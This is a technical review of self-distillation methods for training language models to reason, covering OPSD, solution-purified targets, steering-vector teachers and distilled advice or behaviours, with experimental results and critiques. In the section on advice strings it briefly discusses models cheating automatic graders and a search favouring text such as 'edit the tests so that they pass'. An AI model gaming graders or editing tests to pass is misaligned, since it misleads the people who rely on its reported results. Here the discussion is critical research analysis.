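Qiu and Agarwal looked for the stage where the solution's benefit is lost, using Qwen3 models of the same three sizes. Accuracy after training isn't enough to identify that stage, so they separated four: whether the teacher can use the solution (source), whether the solution improves the teacher's token probabilities (encoding), whether the student learns from those probabilities (transmission), and whether the student applies what it learned when working alone (expression).

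The teacher can clearly use the solution. Qiu and Agarwal first had it write its own answers to problems that the model had failed in all 12 earlier attempts. They then gave it partial attempts that ended just after a mistake, and counted how often it repaired or abandoned the mistake and reached a valid solution.

| Test of the teacher | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems, no solution in the prompt | 2.9% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
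| Hard problems, solution in the prompt | 40.5% | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| Recovery from a mistake, no solution | 48.5% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Recovery from a mistake, with the solution | 74.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% |

A solution to a different problem gave no such benefit and made recovery 7 to 15 points worse, so the solution's relevance matters a great deal when the teacher writes its own answer. However, a third of the teacher's new successes on the hard problems closely reproduced the supplied solution, and fewer than half contained a self-contained derivation.

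The teacher was much worse at noticing mistakes. Qiu and Agarwal took 200 attempts at each model size and cut each one off at two points, once before a mistake and once after it. They asked the teacher whether the work so far was correct. With the solution in its prompt, it flagged only 13.0 to 25.5 per cent of the faulty excerpts, and it judged both excerpts from an attempt correctly in 6.5 to 13.0 per cent of cases. The grading program could not read between 3 and 21 per cent of the teacher's responses and counted them as wrong, so the true figures may be somewhat higher, though still poor.

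A teacher can evidently reach the right answer after a mistake without noticing it, because it can solve the problem again from the solution in its prompt. This is a serious problem for the idea that reading solutions teaches a model to monitor itself. If the teacher doesn't recognise the student's errors, its advantage comes from knowing a correct solution rather than from judging the student's work.

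However, OPSD uses the teacher's token probabilities rather than its verdicts, and those probabilities might be sensitive to errors that the teacher fails to report. If so, teacher and student should disagree more on wrong attempts than on right ones. Qiu and Agarwal found that in most settings the amount of disagreement distinguished wrong attempts from right ones little better than chance, whether or not the teacher was shown the solution.

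Another experiment tested whether the teacher could help choose the next step. Just before a known mistake, the student wrote four possible continuations of 128 tokens each. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the continuation whose probability rose most when the teacher was shown the solution led to success 63.1 per cent of the time, compared with 57.4 per cent for the continuation the student rated most probable. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, the differences were 0.7 and −1.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from noise.

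The teacher's probabilities may still contain useful information. At 135 decision points in Qwen3-4B, the researchers compared the student's preferred next token with the training target's. Always choosing the better of the two with hindsight would have raised the success rate by an estimated 11.3 points. But a separate model trained to make this choice without hindsight did no better than guessing. OPSD cannot make this choice either, because it trains the student towards the teacher at every position.

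**Transmission.** After one pass through 3,200 problems, students did better if their thinking-mode teachers had not been shown the solutions. When tested with thinking off, these students led by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points, from the smallest model to the largest, in average score across five competitions. Only the smallest model's lead could be due to chance. At step 20, the students whose teachers saw the solutions had been ahead by one or two points, so an experiment that ended there would have favoured showing the solutions.

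Qiu and Agarwal also trained students on problems that the model had failed in all 16 attempts with thinking off, going through the set about 16 times. The teacher's prompt contained the solutions, but the students still solved only 3.2 to 7.2 per cent of these problems afterwards with thinking off, compared with 61.7 to 78.2 per cent with thinking on. There were only 60, 24 and 11 such problems for the three models, so the students received very few updates.

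One comparison does favour showing the teacher the solution. Purified OPSD, a variant from another team, discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone and keeps the student closer to the starting model. Qiu and Agarwal ran it with thinking on throughout. After 100 steps, the students were 0.7 to 1.9 points above the starting models, while ordinary OPSD left them 1.9 to 3.6 points below. The solution must have contributed to that gain, because in this setup a teacher without it would be identical to the student and teach it nothing. The problem may therefore lie less in the solution than in how OPSD turns it into a training target.

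In the last stage, the researchers replaced some of the OPSD updates with fine-tuning on verified corrections. A teacher that was shown the solution and a repair instruction wrote each correction, continuing the student's work from just after a mistake. This training made the students better at predicting corrections on new problems, but when they continued from a mistake by themselves, they succeeded less often than students trained with ordinary OPSD.

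Training only on corrections also lowered accuracy on the five competitions, by 7.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.4 for the 8-billion one. This part of the audit was a small pilot with 25 and 20 test problems, and the starting models already recovered from 86 to 92 per cent of the mistakes, which left little room for improvement. Still, a student that can predict a correction when shown one may not produce it when it is needed.

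Qiu and Agarwal call the overall pattern "reasoning arbitrage": a model uses its own thinking mode to improve its answers in the other mode.

### Does the teacher's context have to be relevant?

The experiments consistently show that a student can improve without its teacher seeing the problem's solution. The results differ on whether an irrelevant context is worse than a relevant one. Showing the teacher an outline for the wrong problem lowered the score by 2.6 points in PS-OPSD, but showing it a solution to the wrong problem did no harm in OP²SD and sometimes helped.

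Experiments by Zhang, Chow and colleagues partly reconcile these results, because they include a teacher with no reference. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with the original combination of modes and tested it with thinking on. Students whose teachers saw a reference for the wrong problem scored about two points below students whose teachers saw the right one, which is close to the PS-OPSD figure. But the students with wrong-reference teachers still scored 0.7 and 1.6 points above the starting model in the two comparisons, and the student whose teacher had no reference gained 1.8. Even a teacher that saw only a wrong final answer produced a gain of 1.7 points.

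A relevant reference may therefore add a point or two to a gain that mostly comes from the thinking-mode teacher. That amount is visible when the student is tested with thinking on, because the total gains there are small. With thinking off, the student's accuracy depends so heavily on whether it starts to reason at length that a point or two would be easy to miss. OP²SD's largest advantages over OPSD come from tests with thinking off.

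This account is incomplete. In OP²SD, irrelevant information didn't hurt the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which was tested with thinking on. In PS-OPSD, students with the wrong outline didn't improve on the starting model, although their teacher was still in thinking mode if the original settings applied. Most of the relevant comparisons use one to three training runs and 30-question competitions, so a difference of two or three points could be noise.

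How much a reference helps also depends on how the student writes its attempts during training. Zhang, Chow and colleagues tested three references, and all three went from producing gains to producing losses when students wrote long attempts with thinking on instead of short ones with thinking off. The references, teacher and test stayed the same. A claim that solutions or outlines "work" is therefore incomplete unless it states whether thinking was on or off for the teacher, the student and the test.

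### Why a habit of long reasoning is not yet a metacognitive skill

Something general does seem to transfer from a thinking-mode teacher. A student that used to answer briefly starts to work through problems at length, without being told to and without its teacher having seen a solution. Qwen3's long traces contain checks and changes of plan, so the student probably checks its work more often too. Its accuracy also rises, from 19.3 to 44.6 per cent for Qwen3-8B. This habit does fairly well on two of the four conditions for a metacognitive skill: changing the outcome and appearing without a prompt.

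However, the model could already reason at length, and a setting controlled whether it did. Without this training, Qwen3-8B scores 63.1 per cent with thinking on, well above anything these students achieved with thinking off. Zhang, Chow and colleagues found the largest gains on problems that Qwen3-1.7B had never solved in four attempts with thinking off, but already solved 62 per cent of the time with thinking on. Training mainly elicited an existing ability by changing when the model reasons at length, which could still be useful to someone who wants good answers without changing a setting.

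A metacognitive skill also has to respond to what the model notices about its own work. Longer responses can raise accuracy even when the model isn't checking the doubtful steps, so the accuracy tables would not distinguish a student that has learned to write at length on every problem from one that has learned when to slow down. The teachers in the audit missed most of the mistakes they were shown, so a student is unlikely to learn when to slow down from them.

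Training can also make a model check its work less. Some OPSD teachers lower the probability of words that signal reconsideration, and models that already reason at length can lose checks they used to make. Removing or reducing the loss at those words isn't enough to fix this. When Zhang, Chow and colleagues tried it with words such as "wait" and "check", their student models' use of them changed by about 1 per cent at most.

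Researchers could test whether the student has learned a skill or only a change of mode by comparing it with the starting model in thinking mode, with the same number of tokens for each. If the student has only learned to behave as though thinking mode were on, it should be no better than the starting model at finding and fixing its own mistakes.

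## Experiments with teachers steered through their activations

When a student writes "wait" in the middle of a long trace and goes back over a step, a teacher whose prompt includes the solution often gives "wait" a low probability, because the prompt already shows how the work should continue. Training then makes the student less likely to stop and check its work, even though the student doesn't have the solution.

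Two methods from autumn 2026 change the teacher's activations instead of relying on its prompt alone. ST-OPSD (steered-teacher OPSD) still gives the teacher the solution but steers it back towards reconsidering. ACSD (activation-conditioned self-distillation) withholds the solution and uses only a steering vector.

### How a solution suppresses doubt

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted ten words that often express uncertainty, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check". They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained on long reasoning traces, 100 mathematics problems that it solved between an eighth and half of the time. The prompt contained varying amounts of help:

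| Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Uncertainty words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution's final write-up | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including its reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

With the full solution, responses were a seventh as long, which accounts for much of the fall in uncertainty words. But their rate also fell, from about 14 per 1,000 tokens to about 5.

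A model that has the solution has good reason to be confident, but a student trained on its responses may copy the confidence without having the solution. To test this, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses it had written with the full solution in its prompt, and separately on 800 correct responses it had written without help. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8 to 20.2 per cent after the first kind of training, and to 51.0 per cent after the second. However, the responses written with the solution were also about six times shorter, so accuracy may have fallen because the student learned to do less working rather than to doubt less.

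They also trained the model with GRPO while penalizing every use of the ten words, even in correct responses. Accuracy fell, though by less than it did under SDPO. This is direct evidence that discouraging the words can lower accuracy. The experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of reduced checking, because responses became shorter here too, and the penalty also applied to ordinary uses of words such as "check".

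The same model lost about 40 per cent of its accuracy on AIME 2024 when trained with SDPO with the full solution in the teacher's prompt. GRPO raised its accuracy slightly, from 54.7 to 56.0 per cent. The loss under SDPO was smaller when the teacher saw only the write-up. It was larger when the teacher's weights slowly followed the student's, presumably because the teacher then grew more confident as the student did.

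SDPO also shortens responses to chemistry questions, but accuracy on them rises. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the chemistry set's lack of variety. It has 2,400 questions of only six main types, and the test questions come from the same set. They then trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training set and made responses up to eight times shorter. But on new competition problems, it hurt performance most when the training set was smallest. A student can evidently do well on familiar problems after losing habits that it needs on unfamiliar ones.

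### Losses in models that already reason at length

In the original OPSD experiments, the student generated its training attempts with thinking off. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, turned thinking on for these attempts, since these models rely on long traces in normal use. They trained five models on 15,000 mathematics problems, with the reference solution in the teacher's prompt. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

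| Model | Before training | After OPSD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0 | 68.3 |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2 | 60.4 |

They repeated the training with two more random seeds, and all 15 runs ended below the starting model, though OLMo's loss is small enough to be chance. The scores depended heavily on the text the student wrote in training. Tested with thinking on, Qwen3-4B still scored 59.0 per cent after training on attempts written with thinking off, but 53.2 per cent after training on attempts written with thinking on.

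To test whether the solution caused the damage, Kaur and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to teach the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Without the solution, the teacher raised the student's accuracy from 37.2 to 39.2 per cent. With the solution, the teacher lowered the student's accuracy to 35.0 per cent. The small rise could be due to chance, but the gap between the two students probably isn't. Both students' training attempts stopped at 4,096 tokens, so short attempts can't be the whole cause of the damage.

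The damage appeared at higher token limits. The OPSD students matched or beat the original models with a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but only matched them or fell behind with about 32,000 or more. Their average response shrank from about 19,400 tokens to 15,400. A model with the solution in its prompt can write much shorter responses and still solve the problems, but the students learned to write shorter responses without having the solution.

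Kaur and colleagues then scored identical student text with the larger teacher, once with answer information in its prompt and once without. In one attempt that reached the right answer, the student began a self-correction with "but", and the informed teacher gave that word a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student did. The uninformed teacher supported such words. These passages were hand-picked, but the trained students changed in the same direction. The student's use of "wait" fell from 3.85 times per 1,000 tokens before training to 3.79 after training with the uninformed teacher and 2.54 after training with the informed one.

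The shift was milder in the five OPSD students. Verification words such as "check" fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, and backtracking words such as "wait" fell only from 6.45 to 6.29. Responses were also shorter, so the number of verification words per response fell by a third. The change in density alone seems too small to explain a six-point loss, and Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown cause and effect.

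Another of their results suggests that uncertainty words may matter less than the decisions around them. When an uninformed teacher trained the student only at these words, accuracy reached 38.5 per cent, compared with 38.6 per cent for training at an equal number of random positions.

### Purified OPSD

If the solution distorts the teacher's predictions, one remedy is to estimate the distortion and subtract it. Shen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Purified OPSD*, use a third copy of the model that sees the solution but not the problem. Whatever this copy predicts, they argue, comes from the solution and will be of no use to a student without one. They build the training target from three sets of probabilities:

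$$P_{\text{target}}(v)\;\propto\;P_0(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{both}}(v)}{p_{\text{solution}}(v)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here v is a candidate next token. The original model gives v probability p<sub>0</sub> when the prompt contains only the problem, p<sub>both</sub> when it contains the problem and the solution, and p<sub>solution</sub> when it contains only the solution. The constant β sets the strength of the correction and is 1 in the main experiments. A further step limits extreme ratios.

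Suppose the only candidates are "wait" and "so", and the original model gives "wait" 30 per cent. With the solution added, this drops to 5 per cent. If the copy that sees only the solution also gives "wait" 5 per cent, the ratio is 1 and the target stays at 30 per cent, whereas ordinary OPSD would train the student towards 5 per cent. If the solution-only copy gave "wait" 2 per cent, the target would rise to 52.5 per cent, because seeing the problem made "wait" more likely.

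Shen, Tong and colleagues tested four long-reasoning models, each on two training sets. On the same three competitions, Purified OPSD raised accuracy over the starting model by 1.5 to 4.2 points in all eight cases, while ordinary OPSD changed it by −2.3 to +0.5 points. Both methods' figures come from their best checkpoints.

Their word counts suggest that informed teachers don't always suppress doubt. During ordinary OPSD, the number of uncertainty words in Qwen3-8B's test responses fell from 73,000 to 40,000. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses it rose from 71,000 to 115,000, because uses of "wait" rose from 34,000 to 83,000. Accuracy did not improve, so the extra "waits" were probably repetition. Purified OPSD kept both models' totals close to where they started.

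The researchers attribute OPSD's failure to memorised solutions because the solution-only copy accounts for most of the difference between teacher and student. But that copy also lacks the problem, so its predictions would differ greatly from the student's anyway. The student also probably saw each problem at most once, as in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

It is also unclear which part of the method preserves the checks. The target starts from the original model's probabilities, and that alone would keep the student's behavior close to what it was before.

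Independent work does support the accuracy result. Qiu and Agarwal trained OLMo-3-7B-Think with the same loss and changed only the target. After 100 steps, accuracy had risen from 55.8 per cent to 58.5 with the purified target and fallen to 52.4 with the ordinary one. The purified target gave higher accuracy in all three runs.

### Building a steering vector

Purified OPSD corrects the teacher's output. A steering vector acts earlier, on the hidden states. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a hidden state, which is a list of several thousand numbers that the next layer takes as input. To build a vector for some behaviour, researchers collect hidden states from places where the model shows the behaviour and from places where it doesn't. They average each group and subtract:

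$$d=\frac{1}{|I^+|}\sum_{i\in I^+}h_i-\frac{1}{|I^-|}\sum_{i\in I^-}h_i,\qquad u=\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert},\qquad \tilde h=h+\alpha u$$

I<sup>+</sup> and I<sup>−</sup> are the two groups of examples, and h<sub>i</sub> is the hidden state for example i. Dividing d by its length gives a vector u of length 1, so α alone sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.

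If hidden states had only two numbers and averaged (5, 2) with the behaviour and (2, −2) without it, the difference would be (3, 4), which has length 5, and u would be (0.6, 0.8). With α set to 2, a hidden state of (1, 1) would become (2.2, 2.6). Later layers process the changed state together with the rest of the text, so the same vector can make "wait" much more likely at one point and have hardly any effect at another.

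Averaging many examples should cancel out their subject matter, but it won't cancel other consistent differences between the two groups. For example, if a model does most of its checking late in a trace, a vector built from checks will partly represent being late in a trace. Both methods below build their vectors from the model before training, so the vectors can only strengthen or weaken tendencies the model already has.

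### ST-OPSD

In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct two faults in OPSD's teacher. The teacher makes reconsideration less likely, and it makes phrases such as "the example solution uses" more likely, which the student then repeats without having seen an example. They built a vector for each fault from responses to 64 problems, which they kept out of the training set.

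The researchers built the reconsideration vector from traces that the model wrote without the solution. They made separate vectors for verification, backtracking and hedging by comparing sentences that begin with a phrase such as "let me check", "wait" or "maybe" with sentences that begin with none of these. They then combined the three vectors, choosing weights to bring the teacher's probabilities for such words back towards those of the model without the solution.

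For the reference vector, they used traces written with the solution in the prompt. They compared only passages that followed a reconsideration word, separating those that cited the solution from those that didn't. A broader comparison might have weakened the teacher's overall use of the solution.

During training, the teacher still sees the solution, but its hidden state at layer 22 becomes

$$\tilde h = h-\alpha_{\text{ref}}\,v_{\text{ref}}+\alpha_{\text{recon}}\,v_{\text{recon}}$$

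The student gets no steering vector in training or testing. Chen and colleagues chose the two steering strengths so that the teacher's responses would be about as long as the original model's and cite a solution after a pause about as often. They therefore aim to restore the original model's habits rather than go beyond them.

After 200 steps, average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 was:

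| Student | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.4 | 65.3 | 63.9 |
| OPSD | 52.5 | 58.9 | 60.6 |
| OPSD with a random vector | 50.0 | 60.0 | 57.5 |
| Purified OPSD | 59.4 | 64.2 | 62.5 |
| ST-OPSD | 61.1 | 66.1 | 63.3 |

The random vector had the same length as the real one, so the recovery depends on the vector's direction and not on disturbing the teacher. Purified OPSD also undid most of the damage, but in these runs it never beat the starting model.

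Each score is based on 360 responses, four to each of 90 problems. On Qwen3-4B, ST-OPSD got 31 more responses right than OPSD, but only 6 more than the starting model. Compared with their starting models, the Qwen3-8B student got 3 more right and the OLMo student got 2 fewer. These results are fairly good evidence that steering repairs OPSD, but very weak evidence that the student ends up better than it began.

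Citations of an unseen solution were far less common after ST-OPSD than after OPSD. After OPSD, 66.7 per cent of Qwen3-4B's responses contained one, as did 63.9 per cent of Qwen3-8B's and 32.2 per cent of OLMo's. After ST-OPSD, the figures were 13.1, 19.2 and 13.3 per cent. The models scored between 13.6 and 20.6 per cent before any training, when they had no solution to cite, so the measure's word list, which includes "the user said", must catch some innocent phrases.

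The evidence on checking is less clear. OPSD barely changed how often the students used reconsideration words. The rate went from 13.7 to 13.9 per 1,000 tokens for Qwen3-4B and from 14.2 to 13.6 for Qwen3-8B. ST-OPSD raised the rates to 15.0 and 16.8, respectively. The steered teacher therefore made its students write more of these words, but a drop in their use can't explain the lower accuracy after OPSD. Purified OPSD gave Qwen3-4B a slightly higher rate than ST-OPSD did, but lower accuracy. Nobody tested whether the additional checks caught errors.

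Chen and colleagues also tested each vector alone on Qwen3-4B. The resulting students scored higher than those trained with ordinary OPSD but lower than the starting model. Adding the vectors directly to the starting model as it answered test questions barely changed its accuracy.

They also tried to get the same behaviour by prompting the teacher to double-check every step, recompute anything doubtful without consulting the example, and not mention the example. The student trained with this teacher did worse than one trained with ordinary OPSD.

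One possible reason is that the teacher only scores the student's text, and an instruction may shift those scores too little or in the wrong places. The comparison was also uneven, since the researchers tuned the vectors to produce the right word probabilities but describe only one wording of the instruction. The solution stayed in the prompt, so the result gives little evidence about a teacher that has an instruction but no solution.

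A teacher steered with the reconsideration vector but not given the solution would be a more useful test of whether checking can be taught. If thinking were on for both copies, the vector would be the only difference between teacher and student. ACSD uses this design with a different vector.

### ACSD

The teacher in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* differs from the student only in its steering vector, so the starting model is the right control. Any gain beyond what a random vector produces can be attributed to the steering.

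The researchers first had the model attempt 512 problems four times each. For their main model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, one group contained the attempts that reached the right answer within 8,192 tokens. The other contained all the rest, whether wrong, unfinished or correct but longer. They scaled every hidden state to length 1 and took the difference between the two groups' averages, scaled to length 1, as the vector d. The teacher's hidden states then become

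$$\tilde h_t=h_t+\alpha\,\lVert h_t\rVert\,d$$

so the push is always the same fraction of the hidden state's size. On the main model, that fraction is 0.3.

They chose the layer and strength by having the model finish partial attempts from the second group on 256 other problems. With the best setting, 66.0 per cent of the continuations were correct, compared with 26.6 per cent without steering. The student then trained for 200 steps. The table gives average accuracy on four competitions, the usual three and AIME 2026.

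| Model | Before training | OPSD | GRPO | ACSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 67.6 | 69.0 | 70.8 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.4 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 64.1 | 65.5 | 65.4 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.3 | 66.0 | 66.4 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.3 | 65.2 | 64.7 | 65.3 |

ACSD came first on every model, though its lead over OPSD on Qwen3-4B is only 0.1 points.

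OPSD improved every model in the ACSD experiments, but Kaur and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found that it made similar models worse. One difference is that the ACSD experiments kept OPSD's cap on the loss, which Zhao and colleagues say prevents training from collapsing. But Qiu and Agarwal found that performance after OPSD ended up below the starting model's, with or without the cap.

The choice of checkpoint probably matters more. The table reports results from selected good checkpoints, following OPSD's practice. In ACSD's separate run of OPSD, the score rose above the main model's starting 67.6 early on but had dropped to 67.4 by step 100. ACSD's gains also come from selected checkpoints, so they are probably somewhat too high.

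The researchers replaced the steering vector with a random one, with a copy whose numbers were shuffled, and with its exact reverse. In all three cases the student's accuracy declined as training went on, whereas it kept improving with the original vector. The improvement therefore depends on the vector's direction, but these controls don't show what that direction represents.

Two other steering vectors help separate the effect of length from that of correctness. The first came from comparing 914 correct attempts that finished within the length limit with 913 correct attempts that ran over it. It improved the student throughout training, even though it couldn't capture any difference between right and wrong attempts. The second came from comparing 221 correct attempts with 221 wrong ones of nearly the same length. It helped at first, but the student's accuracy later fell below the starting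 model's.

The second vector came from far fewer attempts, which may have made it less precise, but this is probably not the main reason it failed. A full ACSD vector built from only 64 attempts at 16 problems still brought the student to 70.8 per cent. However, the difference between right and wrong attempts of equal length may be subtler, and so take more examples to capture.

ACSD's full vector also reflects attempt length more than its description suggests. The two comparisons account for all 2,048 attempts, so about four-fifths of the second group must have been correct attempts that ran long. The vector therefore mostly contrasts short correct attempts with long ones, and a student could gain from it by wasting fewer tokens without becoming better at finding its own mistakes. However, the full vector reached a higher peak than the one built from correct attempts alone, so the wrong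 and unfinished attempts seem to help.

The researchers also checked which words the teacher's signal would make more or less likely in 256 of the main model's traces. Where the model was weighing up its uncertainty, ACSD raised "wait" and "actually" and lowered "perhaps", "probably", "but" and "however". Where the model stated its final answer, ACSD raised "therefore" and "thus" and lowered "but" and "however", while OPSD did the opposite.

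The signal discourages hedging but encourages words that begin a revision, and it encourages the model to conclude once it reaches an answer. This is more specific than a general push towards confidence. The student could be learning to time its checks better, or it could equally be learning an economical style in which it either revises or moves on. The measurements show which way training pushed the student, but not whether the finished student corrected more errors.

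The idea that the student acquires a skill from its teacher is hard to reconcile with how the steered models performed by themselves. Every student clearly outperformed the original model, but none of the five steered models did when they answered test problems from the beginning. Adding the vector lowered the main model's accuracy from 67.6 to 25.6 per cent and that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 40.4 to 13.8 per cent. The other three models, which used weaker steering, changed by between −1.9 and +0.1 points.

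A student that perfectly matched the main model's teacher would write like the steered model and presumably do about as badly, so the gain must come from moving only part of the way toward the teacher. The cap on the loss, the small number of updates and the teacher's scoring only text written by the student all limit how far the student moves. The vector may be better understood as a useful direction for adjusting the model than as a way to make a copy that reasons better.

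**From easy problems to hard ones.** Some of what the vector represents carries over within mathematics. The researchers built one vector from DeepMath problems with a difficulty rating of 3 or below, and another from problems rated 7 to 10. They used each to train the main model on the hard problems. Students reached 70.6 per cent with the vector from easy problems and 71.0 with the vector from hard ones, compared with 67.6 before training. A vector from the original training set, used on the same hard problems, gave 70.1.

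The vector is evidently not tied to particular problems or to one level of difficulty. However, this is transfer of the vector that steers the teacher. The student practised on hard problems in every case, so the experiment doesn't show that a student trained on easy problems would do better on hard ones.

ACSD also improved the main model's programming. On LiveCodeBench v6, accuracy in a single attempt rose from 49.6 to 51.0 per cent, and the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts rose from 65.7 to 70.9 per cent. With OPSD, single-attempt accuracy stayed at 49.6 per cent and the 12-attempt figure rose to 66.3 per cent.

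But the researchers built a new vector for this experiment from attempts at problems on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and trained the student on 5,000 Codeforces problems. The result shows that the procedure works in a second subject, but not that anything learned in mathematics carried over. To test for transfer, they could evaluate the mathematics-trained student on LiveCodeBench or use the mathematics vector to steer a programming teacher.

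## Experiments that distil an instruction or a workflow

People can read an instruction, but they have to infer what a steering vector does from its effects. The prompted teacher in the ST-OPSD experiments still had the reference solution. Other researchers have come closer to teaching a technique without also supplying the solution, using lists of lessons, short named behaviours, and programs that make a model plan before it solves a problem.

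### Lessons the model wrote for itself

Qwen3-8B wrote the lessons that Ye and colleagues distilled, using its own solutions and without being told which answers were right. The researchers picked the best of 300 lists of lessons. The student produced from that list averaged 80.9 per cent on mathematics, only about a point more than the 79.7 per cent average for students produced from randomly chosen lists.

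Teacher and student both had thinking on, so the gain can't come from a change of mode, as it could in OPSD. As in mathematics, students trained on games and medical questions did better than the original model with the same text in its prompt:

| Task and model | Model alone | Text in the prompt | Text distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake, a grid navigation game, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 38.3 |
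| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 9.4 | 48.4 | 53.9 |
| Medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 76.3 |

A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would only match the results in the middle column, so training must add something beyond the text. Training a control student on a teacher given an irrelevant list of the same length would show how much of the gain comes from the lessons.

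Ye and colleagues also tested the mathematics student on IF-Eval, which measures whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as those about format. It scored 80.8 per cent, compared with 81.3 before training. The distillation did little damage, but the result is weak evidence about transfer because lessons about mathematics would help little on such a test.

### Advice that people can read

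Advice string distillation is a proposal to replace reinforcement learning with a much wider use of this recipe. An advice string is any text that helps a model with a task when it is in the prompt. A search program would generate many variants, perhaps using a language model to suggest changes, and keep those that score best. A person would read the winner, edit it if needed, and either reject it or distil it into the weights. Training a capable model might take thousands of these strings, with later ones building on skills from earlier ones.

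The main claimed benefit is that people could read what each round of training is meant to teach. Reinforcement learning rewards any answer that an automatic grader accepts, even if the grader is wrong or the model cheated, and the resulting change to the weights comes with no explanation. Optimizing an advice string for a high score instead produces a text that someone can inspect before it affects the model.

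The evidence for the proposal is thin. Its main example comes from a contest set by the mathematician Terence Tao, in which competitors write a cheat sheet to help a language model judge whether one algebraic equation implies another. A leading entry contains 46 named rules, which shows how detailed such a text can be, but nobody distilled it into a model. It is also readable only in a limited sense, because some rules return "true" for a particular pattern of repeated variables with no reason given, and others are openly heuristic. A student that learned all 46 rules would be able to classify one type of problem, which is far from a metacognitive skill. Ye and colleagues provide better evidence, since they searched for a useful text and distilled it successfully, though on a small scale.

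Critics doubt that self-distillation alone can scale enough to replace reinforcement learning. They also argue that, if it did, the original problem would return, because the search still selects whatever scores highest. If exploiting the grader is the easiest way to score well, the search will tend to find a text that encourages the model to do so. A person reading that text would probably catch "edit the tests so that they pass", but might miss a subtler exploit in the middle of a long list.

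A further difficulty is that the text describes the teacher's prompt rather than the change in the student. Two people could agree on what an instruction means and still be surprised by the habits a model learns from it.

### Named behaviours, in the prompt and in the weights

A program can also look up different advice for each problem. *Metacognitive Reuse* (Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) did this with "behaviours", each a name and a short instruction. For example, "systematic_counting" is an instruction to count possibilities by considering each digit's contribution without overlap. To create them, the model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B solved a problem, criticised its own solution, and turned the criticism into behaviours that might help with similar problems.

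Sixteen attempts at each of 60 past AIME questions yielded 1,457 behaviours. Some are general, such as estimating whether an answer is reasonable, but others are mathematical knowledge rather than metacognitive skills. The prompt used to elicit behaviours gives the formula for the area of a circle as an example.

The researchers first put the behaviours in the prompt. For each new AIME problem, a program retrieved the 40 behaviours that seemed most relevant. Across the MATH and AIME tests, models used up to 46 per cent fewer tokens with behaviours in their prompts than without them, and their accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly.

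They then tried to train the behaviours into the weights. The 70-billion-parameter model acted as the teacher, writing solutions with relevant behaviours in its prompt. They fine-tuned four smaller student models on only the questions and solutions, without the list of behaviours. Control students trained on the same teacher's ordinary solutions to the same questions. This is a good control because it accounts for the teacher's greater ability, which was a problem in Orca 2.

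On AIME 2024 and 2025, the students trained with behaviours were more accurate than the controls at nearly every token limit. Their training solutions were correct only slightly more often (44.4 per cent compared with 42.7 per cent), so this probably doesn't explain their higher accuracy.

Didolkar and colleagues argue that the students learned useful ways of reasoning, and not merely to be brief, because they scored higher at the same token limit. But brevity could also explain the higher scores. The limits ran from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, which is tight for AIME problems, and the students trained with behaviours wrote shorter solutions, so they could finish more problems before reaching the limit. Tests at much higher limits would help to separate the two explanations.

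The two experiments used different models, so they don't show whether behaviours have different effects in the prompt and in the weights. Putting behaviours in the prompt saved tokens in models that could already reason at length, while fine-tuning raised accuracy most clearly in models such as Qwen2.5-14B that had not been trained to do so. A fair comparison would test the same model with the behaviours in its prompt and with them trained into its weights.

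The experiment also differs from the usual form of self-distillation in this field. The teacher was a larger model, the students trained on its text instead of their own, and the behaviours for each training problem came from an earlier attempt at that same problem. The teacher's prompt could therefore contain hints that a student could not reconstruct.

*Beyond Meta-Reasoning* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores lessons in prompts instead of changing the model's weights. In its method, Metacognitive Consolidation, one model plays three roles. A Reasoner proposes a solution, a Monitor looks for errors in it, and a Controller accepts it, patches it or orders a new attempt. After each batch of problems, the program summarises what went well and badly into lessons for each role and adds them to the prompts for the next batch.

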